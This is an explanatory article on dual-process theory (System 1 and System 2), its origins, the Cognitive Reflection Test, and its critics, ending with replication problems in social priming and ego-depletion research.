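# System 1 and System 2: dual-process theory, its popularity and its critics

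## What are System 1 and System 2, and where did the idea come from?

Dual-process theory is a family of theories in psychology which hold that people think in two ways. One, popularly called System 1, is fast and takes little effort, as when a person recognises a friend's face. The other, System 2, is slow and takes concentration, as when someone works out a square root by hand. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced these names in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, made them famous with the book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

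The usual illustration is a small arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Almost everyone thinks first of 10 cents. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published Nobel lecture, gives the reason: $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for an answer. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Call the price of the ball x. The bat then costs x + 1.00, so

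x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Checking an answer takes a few seconds, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got the problem wrong.

In Kahneman's explanation of the bat-and-ball problem, a fast process supplies the answer of 10 cents. The person may then check that answer and, if it fails, work out another, but most people check only lightly, so the first answer usually stands. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, calls this kind of theory default-interventionist, because the fast response is the default and holds unless deliberation intervenes. On this view, every intuitive error involves two failures, one in producing the wrong answer and another in not correcting it. When deliberation does intervene, it may only adjust the first answer, usually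 by too little, or it may replace the answer by applying a rule, as the bat-and-ball problem requires. Time pressure, a second task and even a good mood make people worse at correcting their first answer.

There is decent evidence that 10 cents comes to mind first even for people who end up answering 5 cents. Frederick (2005) reports in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* that respondents often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents next to it, but never did the reverse. Frederick also asked people to guess what percentage of others would solve the problem. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92 percent, while those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves.

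Steven Sloman's *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996) proposed a different arrangement, in which one system works by association, following similarity and closeness in time, while the other applies rules to symbols. Both can work on the same problem at once and produce different solutions. Evans calls such theories parallel-competitive. In the default-interventionist model, a person who blurts out 10 cents may never have begun to deliberate about the price. In a parallel model, the rule-based process was running from the start, but the person gave the associative answer. Sloman also took a person's ability to believe two contradictory things at once as a sign of two systems, a criterion that Evans and Stanovich reject in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). Frederick's 92 percent fits the default-interventionist model a little better, since people who sensed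 a conflict would be unlikely to rate the problem so easy, though their guesses about other people are weak evidence of what went on in their own heads.

### From William James to the labels

The distinction is much older than the terms "System 1" and "System 2". In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James wrote that much of our thinking is a sort of reverie in which each image suggests the next, and that the higher animals probably think this way too. He argued that such associative thinking can only reproduce past experience, whereas reasoning proper can help us out of situations we have never met before.

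The term "dual process" entered the psychology of reasoning in 1975, in the title of a paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. They used a puzzle of Wason's in which four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and a rule states that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, since only a card with an A and without a 3 could break it. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone. As Evans recounts, the choices followed a crude habit of picking the cards that the rule mentions. Participants showed no awareness of the habit and explained their choices as attempts to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that the explanations were rationalisations of choices with unconscious causes. So in this early version, deliberation justifies the fast response afterwards rather than correcting it.

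Over the next two decades researchers on learning, social judgment and reasoning built two-process theories of their own, often without knowing of each other's work, and each brought its own vocabulary: heuristic and analytic, experiential and rational, implicit and explicit. Stanovich gathered them up in the 1999 book *Who Is Rational?*, whose main business was a dispute about human irrationality. Psychologists had collected many experiments in which people break the rules of logic or probability. Critics replied that the participants had merely slipped, or misread the question, or that the experimenters had applied the wrong rule. Stanovich's approach was to ask which people gave which answers, and two kinds of processing helped to explain the pattern. The book listed a dozen or so existing theories in one table and headed the columns System 1 and System 2, neutral terms that favoured no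 single theory. A 2000 article by Stanovich and Richard West carried the labels to a wider audience, and both Kahneman and Frederick credit the labels to that article. (Evans and Stanovich themselves now prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processing.)

The table also paired off the properties that theorists had ascribed to each kind of thinking. A short version of such lists, drawn from Evans and Stanovich and Kahneman, looks like this:

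| System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Automatic | Controlled |
| Effortless | Effortful |
| Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Parallel | Serial |
| Associative | Rule-based |
| Tied to context | Abstract |
| Does not need working memory | Needs working memory |

Working memory briefly holds a small amount of information while a person works with it, such as the digits of a sum in progress. Different rows come from different theorists. Sloman contributed the associative and rule-based pair, for instance, while others added that System 1 evolved early and is shared with animals. No single study supports the whole combined list. By 2004 Stanovich's count of the theories had risen to 23. Evans and Stanovich, who had both drawn up such tables, later wrote that doing so "seemed a good idea at the time".

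### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed a mechanism for how a fast process goes wrong, which they called attribute substitution. A person asked to judge something difficult instead judges something related that comes to mind more easily, and reports the result as an answer to the original question without noticing the swap.

The best test of the idea uses Tom W., a fictitious graduate student whom Kahneman and Amos Tversky invented in the 1970s. Tom is intelligent, tidy, fond of corny puns and not much interested in people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated the relative sizes of the fields. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky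 wrote the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the small fields (the correlation between resemblance and estimated size was −0.65), and they told the third group that it was based on personality tests of doubtful validity. Anyone who took that warning seriously should have relied on the size of the fields, which would have produced roughly the opposite ranking to resemblance. Instead, the third group's likelihood rankings almost matched the resemblance rankings, with a correlation of 0.97.

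Kahneman finds it hard to believe that graduate students who had been taught statistics took "likely" to mean something close to "similar", and his doubt seems reasonable. They had the knowledge to answer the question but didn't use it.

It is less clear whether the bat-and-ball error is a case of substitution. The easier question would be one in which the bat costs $1.00. A 2018 blog post, *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, describes an unpublished draft in which Meyer, Spunt and Frederick tested this by asking people to recall the problem. Of those who had answered 5 cents, 94 percent recalled it correctly, against 61 percent of those who had answered 10 cents. The gap supports substitution, but most people who answered 10 cents still remembered the problem correctly. Printing "more than the ball" in bold raised the success rate only from 24 to 29 percent. Even when the researchers added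 a hint that 10 cents was not the answer, 13 percent of people wrote 10 cents.

*Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought this model to general readers and extended it to a much wider range of topics. Kahneman used the two systems to organise decades of work on risk, overconfidence and expert intuition, along with then-popular findings on priming (the influence of unnoticed cues on behaviour) and ego depletion (the idea that self-control runs down with use). He also used the phrase "what you see is all there is" for the habit of building a coherent story from the information at hand without allowing for what is missing.

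Kahneman did not mean the systems literally. He had already called his terms "anthropomorphic" in his Nobel lecture, and in the book he calls the systems fictitious characters and says that neither is located in any one part of the brain. He used them because readers follow a sentence about a character who does things more easily than one about a class of mental processes. Evans and Stanovich likewise cite the book as a case where "systems" means little more than two types of processing.

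Three years before Kahneman's book, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the same distinction to public policy in *Nudge* (2008), using the names Automatic System and Reflective System. They argue that busy people rely heavily on the Automatic System, rather than reflecting on every choice as textbook economics assumes, so the layout of a choice affects what they pick. Someone has to design the form or arrange the cafeteria, and will influence others whether or not they intend to. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that designers should steer people towards what those people would themselves judge better, while leaving every option open. The best-known example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. The distinction explains why such a default might work, but only field trials can show how large its effect is.

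### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick made the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) by adding two questions to the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half? The answer is day 47, because the patch doubled the next day, but many people say day 24. The score is the number of right answers out of three.

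Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people in 35 studies over 26 months from January 2003. Most were undergraduates in the American Midwest and Northeast. The mean score was 1.24; a third of respondents got nothing right and 17 percent got everything right. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18 and those at the University of Toledo 0.57. People picnicking before a fireworks display in Boston (1.53) did slightly better than members of a Harvard student choir (1.43), although Frederick suspected some of the picnickers had compared answers.

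The scores also correlated with choices unrelated to the test questions. Frederick asked people to choose between a hypothetical $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Of those with full marks, 60 percent chose to wait, compared with 35 percent of those who scored zero. The difference mostly shrank or disappeared when the choice involved rewards spread over years.

Researchers disagree about what the test measures. Frederick meant it to capture the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. Maggie Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011), argue that it measures "miserly processing", the tendency to do as little mental work as possible. They conjecture that intelligence tests miss this tendency. Others point out that all three items are mathematics problems, and that a person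 who is bad with numbers will fail them however long they reflect.

Some of the evidence favours the sceptics. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* gives a first-person account of disliking effortful thought yet seeing the right answers to the widget and lily-pad questions at once, because ratios and exponential growth had become second nature. The post also describes interviews by Szaszi and colleagues in which some people started on the right track, with no wrong answer to suppress, and others reflected and still got it wrong. A high score on these questions therefore does not prove that a person overrode an intuition.

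Arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation either. Frederick compared the bat and ball with a problem in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), but people miss this version far less often. Its numbers do not suggest an answer. The bat and ball is hard mostly because it has a tempting wrong answer, so the test does seem to measure the ability to resist such answers. It also measures numerical skill, and three questions are too few to show how much each contributes.

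### Stanovich's three minds

Stanovich later used the gap between being able to solve a problem and actually solving it to divide the mind into three levels, as Evans and Stanovich explain. The autonomous mind is a large collection of fast processes, from face recognition to well-drilled habits. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to suppress the fast response and reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from one's beliefs about the world. Tests of fluid intelligence measure differences in this capacity. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and thinking dispositions, such as a readiness to collect evidence before deciding or to consider another point of view. The algorithmic and reflective minds both belong to System 2.

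In the bat-and-ball problem, the autonomous mind produces the answer 10 cents, the reflective level determines whether the person checks it, and the algorithmic level suppresses that answer and does the algebra. Someone can therefore be intelligent and not use that intelligence. Stanovich, who had made a career studying how children learn to read, coined the word dysrationalia in 1993 for irrational thought and action in a person of adequate intelligence.

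If rationality differs from intelligence, it should be possible to test it separately. Stanovich, West and Toplak attempted this in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), which sets out a test of rational thinking to complement the IQ test. Stanovich's earlier studies offer some support for the separation. Evans notes that in those studies, dispositions towards critical thinking helped predict who solved reasoning problems, even after allowing for cognitive ability. But the two overlap, as more intelligent people tend to be better at correcting their intuitions. How much rationality and intelligence differ also varies considerably from task to task.

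In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich asks whose interests the fast processes serve. He starts from Richard Dawkins's picture of bodies as vehicles that genes build and that carry the genes into the next generation. Genes have no aims, so their "interests" are shorthand for the effects that natural selection favoured. Many autonomous responses exist because they helped ancestors to reproduce, and most of the time they also benefit the person, for example by preventing collisions with trees. But the interests of genes and people can conflict. Contraception is the clearest case of people putting their own interests first, since it lets them enjoy the pleasure that evolution attached to sex without having children. The "rebellion" is the use of deliberate thought to pursue a person's own ends when inherited responses would work against them.

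The argument is strongest for inherited responses, but the autonomous mind also contains many that are not inherited. Evans doubts that all fast processes share one evolutionary history, and Stanovich accepts that goals a person adopts after reflection can become automatic through repetition. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking, for example, learned to do so in driving lessons.

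## Are there really two kinds of thinking?

An experienced driver who stops at a red light follows the same rule as a learner, but without thinking about it. The psychologists Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011) that judgment in general works this way. Under their proposal, the unimodel, people use if-then rules for both intuitive and deliberate judgments, and can use the same rules for both.

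Their best example is the gaze heuristic. A fielder catching a high ball watches it while running and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The fielder reaches the right spot without calculating the ball's path, and dogs catch frisbees the same way. Sailors learn the rule deliberately and use it to avoid collisions. If another boat stays at a constant angle, the two will collide, so the sailor changes course.

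On this view, a rule's accuracy depends on how well it fits the environment, and effort is a poor guide to accuracy. People see a printed dot as hollow when its upper part is dark, because they apply the rule that light comes from above. That is normally true outdoors, but on paper the rule produces an illusion. Simple rules can also do as well as elaborate ones. Picking the tennis player whose name one recognises predicted the winners of 128 Wimbledon matches at least as well as the official rankings did, presumably because good players become famous.

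Evans and Stanovich accept that both kinds of thinking follow rules but deny that this makes them the same kind. Any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both follow the rules of addition, but they work in different ways. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had tried to exclude this loose sense of "rule". They point out that a falling apple conforms to Newton's laws without representing them, whereas someone who gets up when the alarm rings is following a rule that people can learn and forget. But they also call the rule about shading hard-wired, and people presumably can't forget a hard-wired rule.

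### Belief against logic

The two sides disagree most usefully about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In 1983 Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed necessarily from pairs of premises. Evans and Stanovich give the combined results of three experiments:

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Is it believable? | Accepted by |
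|---|---|---|---|
| Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | Yes | No | 56% |
| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No | Yes | 71% |
| Some millionaires are not rich people | No | No | 10% |

The premises of the cigarette argument were that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Its conclusion is true but does not follow, since both premises would hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. Averaged over the table, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability by 47.

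Dual-process theorists think that deliberate logic competes with an intuitive response to the conclusion. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think that two rules conflict. In their view, people reach the conclusion from what they already know, that cocaine is addictive and is not a cigarette, and this interferes with the task the experimenter set. Evans and Stanovich concede that the acceptance rates alone cannot show which account is right.

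Defenders of dual-process theory rely on what happens when people have too little time or working memory to think properly. Evans and Curtis-Holmes gave one group two seconds to answer and let another take as long as it liked. De Neys made people hold something else in working memory while they reasoned. Both constraints made people less logical and more swayed by belief. If the task had merely become harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of both belief and logic.

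This is good evidence that logical answers depend more on time and working memory. It is weaker evidence for two mechanisms, because the unimodel also leads to the prediction that people who are short of time or attention will fall back on whichever rule is easier to apply. Evans and Stanovich find that reply implausible. People who answer correctly can usually explain their reasoning, they note, but they know of nobody who has explained a wrong answer by saying that the conclusion was believable. Brain imaging also shows that different regions are active when people answer by belief and by logic. But Kruglanski and Gigerenzer already allow for rules that people apply unconsciously, and two rules with different content might well involve different regions.

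Kruglanski's experiments with Chun make it harder to sort rules into easy intuitive ones and hard deliberate ones. The experiments tested when people use base rates, meaning how common each category is. People used short, simple figures even under mental load, but when they had to combine figures from several subsamples, they used them only if they had attention to spare. Evans and Stanovich can accommodate this by calling the same rule Type 1 or Type 2 depending on whether applying it needs working memory. The remaining disagreement is whether needing working memory is a difference in kind or only in degree.

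In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) compared the two views by fitting explicit models to people's decisions. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, each time after seeing four experts' predictions and how often each expert had been right before. They asked one group to decide quickly and intuitively and the other to reflect and take its time. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds per choice on average and chose the statistically better stock 91 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87 percent for the intuitive group.

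The model that did best is a network with a node for every expert and every stock. Activation passes back and forth between the nodes until the network settles, and the stock with more activation is the predicted choice. The number of rounds predicts how long the person will take, and the final gap between the stocks predicts confidence. This model fit best for 59 percent of participants, and for a majority under each instruction. The other models were rules that people would apply step by step, such as weighting each prediction by the expert's record and adding up the results.

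So people can take longer, feel more reflective and choose slightly better without obviously changing their method. The weighted-adding rule was the best fit for 24 percent of people under the intuitive instruction and 33 percent under the deliberate one. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to detect a modest shift reliably. The display also showed all the information at once, which suits a process that takes everything in together. Forst and Glöckner warn against concluding that intuition and deliberation are always the same process, since other tasks may require people to work through steps in order.

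### Features that come apart

In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul criticized the paired features that theorists ascribe to the two systems, such as fast versus slow and effortless versus effortful. They argued that these features vary by degree, that they do not reliably occur together, and that nobody had shown the two systems to operate independently.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer consider six of the contrasts drawn between the two systems: associative or rule-based, quick or slow, unconscious or conscious, effortless or effortful, heuristic or analytic, and error-prone or rational. If each could vary separately, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A theory in which all six always go together allows only two, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer observe that nobody had checked whether the other 62 occur.

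The features attributed to each system do not seem to occur together reliably. A concert pianist follows rules of music quickly and with little conscious attention, though doing so once took great concentration. Forst and Glöckner's results are less clear-cut. Participants in the deliberate group described their decisions as slower and more conscious than those in the intuitive group did, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how rule-based or sequential they thought their decisions had been.

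Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist ever claimed the features always occur together, and that hardly any theory in psychology could pass such a test. They separate the defining features from those that usually, but not always, accompany them, such as speed and consciousness. By their definition, Type 1 processing is autonomous (it runs whenever its trigger appears) and makes little or no demand on working memory. Type 2 processing needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, or reasoning about suppositions.

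Accuracy is not a defining feature either. Type 1 processing does well in what Evans and Stanovich call benign environments, where useful cues are familiar from practice and nobody is exploiting the person. It does badly in hostile ones, such as a supermarket laid out to increase spending. Evans and Stanovich also reply to Keren and Schul's point about degrees, arguing that people can differ in how carefully they apply Type 2 processing, and in how much they enjoy it, without there being a continuum between Type 2 and Type 1.

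In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the criticism, focusing on whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argued that nobody had shown that these four features form two clusters, that there was good reason to think them unrelated, and that psychologists should give up the typology. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that this criticism applied to an outdated version of the theory. They wrote that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides processes into two types, and that the other features need not correlate with it.

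Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a theory has to make predictions, and that a defining feature yields none if it correlates with nothing else. They also quoted recent passages in which their critics described Type 1 processing as fast and undemanding and Type 2 as slow and effortful, as in the old lists.

The rejoinder refutes the claim that the other features need not line up at all. It is a weaker objection to the 2013 definition, because some of the correlates follow from that definition. Working memory is so limited that thinking that depends on it should usually be slow, get worse when a person has to remember something else, and go better for people with more capacity. These predictions can be tested, and the belief-bias experiments support some of them. The definition gives no similar reason to expect Type 2 processing to be abstract or correct, and Evans and Stanovich no longer treat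 either feature as essential.

The definition is much less successful at picking out Type 1 processing as a single kind of thinking. Type 1 covers emotional responses, learning patterns without noticing, and skills practised until they become automatic. Evans and Stanovich say that these may have little in common beyond their autonomy. They have defined one fairly coherent kind of thinking, which uses working memory, and a large and varied remainder.

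### Right the first time

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, leaves open whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind. The paper challenges what De Neys calls exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce the right answer to a problem that has a tempting wrong one. If that were true, people who end up with the right answer should usually have thought of the wrong one first.

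Researchers have tested for two kinds of thinking with the two-response paradigm, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues used in 2011. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final one. Thompson's participants seldom changed their answers, but some may have deliberated before giving their first one.

Bago and De Neys (2017) tried to prevent this in *Fast logic?*. In the first of four experiments, they only told the 101 participants to answer at once. The second experiment added a strict deadline, the third added a memory task to do at the same time, and the fourth added both. In some problems, belief conflicted with logic. Others resembled this one: of 1,000 people at an event, 995 are IT technicians and 5 are professional boxers. One of them is strong. Is that person more likely to be a boxer or a technician? Technicians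 outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so "technician" is the better answer unless a boxer is more than 199 times as likely as a technician to be strong.

On the default-interventionist model, people should mostly be wrong both times, or wrong at first and then right. Bago and De Neys found that many were right both times. Their correct first answers were quick and confident, and the results hardly changed from the loosest experiment to the strictest. If hidden deliberation had been producing those answers, the deadline and the memory task should have prevented many of them.

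The crossed-out 10 cents on Frederick's bat-and-ball answer sheets may not contradict this, because they come only from people who wrote down both answers. Frederick gives no figure for those who wrote 5 cents straight away. De Neys cites later two-response studies in which people who solved such problems had often been right at the first attempt.

Deliberation still helps. De Neys describes a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which restricting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy on a range of these problems from 62 to 52 percent. The standard theory predicts a drop, but people still gave more than four-fifths as many correct answers as they did without the restrictions. De Neys admits that a determined defender of exclusivity can always say the restrictions were too mild, because nobody has specified how many seconds or how much mental load separate intuition from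 deliberation. This defense avoids refutation only by making exclusivity untestable.

### How does deliberation start?

De Neys also has an argument against exclusivity that doesn't depend on these experiments. On a common account, people start to deliberate when their fast answer conflicts with the answer deliberation would give. But if only deliberation can produce that answer, people would have to deliberate before they could detect the conflict.

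Some theorists suppose that people check their intuitions with light deliberation. De Neys objects that if light effort can produce the slower system's answer, that answer never required hard thought, and if it cannot, people have nothing to check their intuition against. A third system to compare the answers would not help, since it would need both of them first. Sloman's parallel model avoids the problem by having both processes run from the start. But then people waste effort whenever intuition would have been enough, and they must either wait for the slow answer or act without knowing whether it agrees with the fast one.

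De Neys proposes that both answers can arise intuitively, with different strengths. Call the strengths I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is then

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation begins when U passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If "boxer" has a strength of 0.9 and "technician" 0.2, then U is 0.3 and the person says "boxer" without further thought. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, U is 0.9 and the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths in turn. Should it reduce "boxer" to 0.2, U falls to 0.5 and the person stops.

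This explains how someone can have the right answer available and still give the wrong one. It also fits Bago and De Neys's experiments, in which people who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to think about it for longer and to change it, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

The formula is provisional. De Neys notes that two weak intuitions of strength 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, and suggests multiplying U by both strengths. But if an unfamiliar problem prompts no intuition, the revised formula gives U = 0, so people would not deliberate about the problems that most require it.

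The argument also doesn't rule out exclusivity as firmly as De Neys suggests. A person might start to deliberate because a single intuition feels shaky, with no rival answer in mind, and the model allows for this. Evans and Stanovich cite evidence that people rethink their answers less when the first one feels right, even on tasks where that feeling is unrelated to accuracy. Such a signal would often fail to warn people of a mistake, but people often do miss their mistakes, so its unreliability is hardly a reason to reject the idea that it triggers deliberation.

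### Is logical intuition logical?

De Neys calls a fast response that respects a rule of logic or probability a "logical intuition". Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which Simon Handley and colleagues asked people to ignore logic and judge only whether a conclusion was believable. People were slower and made more errors when the conclusion was believable but invalid, or unbelievable but valid, which suggests they could not help noticing whether it was valid.

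Handley has since helped cast doubt on that interpretation. In *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues question whether people are responding to validity at all. In *Illusory intuitive inferences*, Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth (2023) attribute the effect to matching, a simple comparison of the conclusion with the premises. Matching also led Wason's participants to pick the cards the rule mentioned. Matching often gives the right result because valid conclusions tend to repeat the wording of their premises. Similarly, people can answer "technician" in the boxer problem without any grasp of probability, just by choosing the larger group.

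De Neys accepts that logical intuitions may depend on surface cues like these, and claims only that the fast answer and the deliberate answer can be the same. There is some evidence that people reach them differently. In a later study by Bago and De Neys, people who were right at first often struggled to explain why, while those who were right after reflection usually could. It would therefore be rash to conclude that intuition uses logic. But even an intuitive shortcut to the right answer would conflict with the default-interventionist account of these problems, which says that the typical person needs to deliberate to get the answer right.

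### Moral judgment

Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgment is a useful second test because it assigns particular answers to intuition and deliberation where there is no agreed right answer. In one dilemma he studied, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Greene associates refusing to push with a fast emotional response, and the utilitarian judgment that one death is better than five with deliberation that overrides the emotion. In a 2004 brain-imaging study, Greene and colleagues found that people who accepted harm for the greater good took unusually long to answer and showed more activity in regions associated with controlled thought.

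The two-response studies went against the theory here as well. De Neys reports that people whose final answer was utilitarian had typically given the same answer at first, although sound justifications for it were more common after they had reflected. This is perhaps unsurprising, since it takes no effort to see that five is more than one. The long response times in Greene's study do not show that people began with the emotional answer and reasoned their way out of it, since they may have been drawn to both answers at once and found it hard to choose.

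## Have the popular evidence and the practical advice held up?

Besides puzzles with tempting wrong answers, *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on research into social priming and ego depletion. Priming seemed to show how much System 1 does in response to cues that people don't notice, and ego depletion seemed to explain why people stop correcting System 1 when their self-control runs down. Both bodies of research came into question soon after the book was published.

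### Social priming

The best-known priming study is by John Bargh, who later joined Melnikoff in attacking the dual-process typology. In 1996 Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked students at New York University to make sentences out of scrambled words. One group's words included some that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "forgetful" and "wrinkle". The researchers then secretly timed the students as they walked down the corridor, and those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly.

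Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the effects in two runs of the experiment, with 30 students each, as d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. The statistic d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary):

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so an effect of 1.04 would equal almost 16 IQ points, an enormous change for a few words to produce.

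Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor and the others 6.39, so there was no sign of slowing. In a second experiment, with 50 students, Doyen and colleagues told the ten experimenters who had been primed, and told half of them to expect primed students to walk slowly and half to expect them to walk fast. Primed students walked more slowly when the experimenter expected it (6.95 seconds against 6.52). When the experimenter expected them to walk fast, the sensors showed no real difference, but the experimenters' stopwatches showed the primed students walking faster.

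Bargh replied that the original experimenters had not known which students were primed. If so, their expectations cannot have produced the original result, but this does not explain why a larger and better-measured study failed to find the effect.

Kahneman took the failure seriously enough to write to Bargh and other priming researchers in 2012, saying that he saw "a train wreck looming" and urging them to replicate their own findings. The joint effort he proposed never happened. Other researchers ran preregistered studies, fixing their methods and analysis in advance. In a 2023 meta-analysis covering many kinds of priming, the preregistered studies had an average effect of d = 0.02, according to Replication Index.

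Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, audited the evidence in the book's priming chapter. Their method relies on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. They estimated the median power of 31 studies at 57 percent, so about 18 of them should have produced significant results. All 31 did. Their R-Index subtracts this excess of successes from the estimated power:

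excess = 100 − 57 = 43
R-Index = 57 − 43 = 14

The excess most likely arose because researchers left failures unpublished or tried different analyses until one worked. The R-Index is far too rough to estimate whether a single study will replicate, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that a particular study has a 14 percent chance. Eleven of the twelve articles scored below 50, so the problem was not confined to Bargh. Schimmack and colleagues also found that one article cited for the effect of frowning on people's emotions had not measured their emotions.

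Kahneman replied in the comments under the audit. He accepted its basic conclusion and wrote that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He admitted the irony that his first paper with Tversky was about researchers' misplaced trust in small samples. When he wrote the book, he had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed. He now saw that small studies should fail fairly often even when the effect is real, so unanimous success was a warning sign. This is a much better response than most authors give, especially since the book had told readers that "disbelief is not an option".

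Kahneman still thought that cues could sometimes influence actions, though not as strongly or as reliably as his chapter suggested. One reason was that a word reliably makes related words easier to recognise, as "nurse" does for "doctor". The psychologist Jeff Bowers objected that the effects of unseen words last only seconds, so they are poor evidence that priming can change behaviour minutes later. The paper *A final word on train wrecks* concedes that the field had problems but maintains that social priming is robust in experiments that compare the same person under different primes.

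### Ego depletion

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply. In the standard experiment, everyone does two tasks, and only the first differs between the groups. In one version, people start by crossing out every letter "e" on a page. On the next page, one group carries on as before while the other has to follow a harder rule that goes against the new habit. Both groups then work on puzzles that, unknown to them, have no solution. If the theory is right, the group that followed the harder rule should give up sooner because it has used more self-control.

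Hundreds of published studies supported the theory of ego depletion, but four large collaborative studies have given mixed results. The first was *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016). *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used different tasks. The newest, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), gave participants a much longer first task.

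| Replication | Sites | People | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 laboratories | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 laboratories | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 laboratories | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues | 14 samples | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The result from Vohs and colleagues is a particular problem for the theory because experts on depletion had proposed the tasks. The main analysis excluded 30 percent of participants, mostly for errors or for not following instructions. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant, but its size was still only 0.08.

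Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, replies that most of the failed replications did not tire people out, and so never tested the theory. He says that Hagger's group used a cut-down computer task after rejecting the procedures he had suggested. The study by Vohs and colleagues gives him some support, because the effect seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, although this result was exploratory. But unless researchers measure depletion separately from its supposed consequences, they can explain away any failure by saying that nobody was depleted.

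Baumeister also argues that the published successes cannot be luck, because luck would have produced just as many results in the opposite direction. This assumes that researchers and journals are equally likely to publish either result. A researcher who expects depletion and finds the reverse is more likely to conclude that the experiment went wrong, and so less likely to publish the result.

Dang's group had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a task that required looking away from a flash. Afterwards, they did worse on a second task that required holding back a response. The effect was similar across the samples, and Baumeister thinks the result should settle the matter. Michael Inzlicht, who once built his own research on the theory, also welcomes the new method, but he titled his commentary *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*. He estimates that a study using the method would need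 about 320 participants, far more than older experiments typically had.

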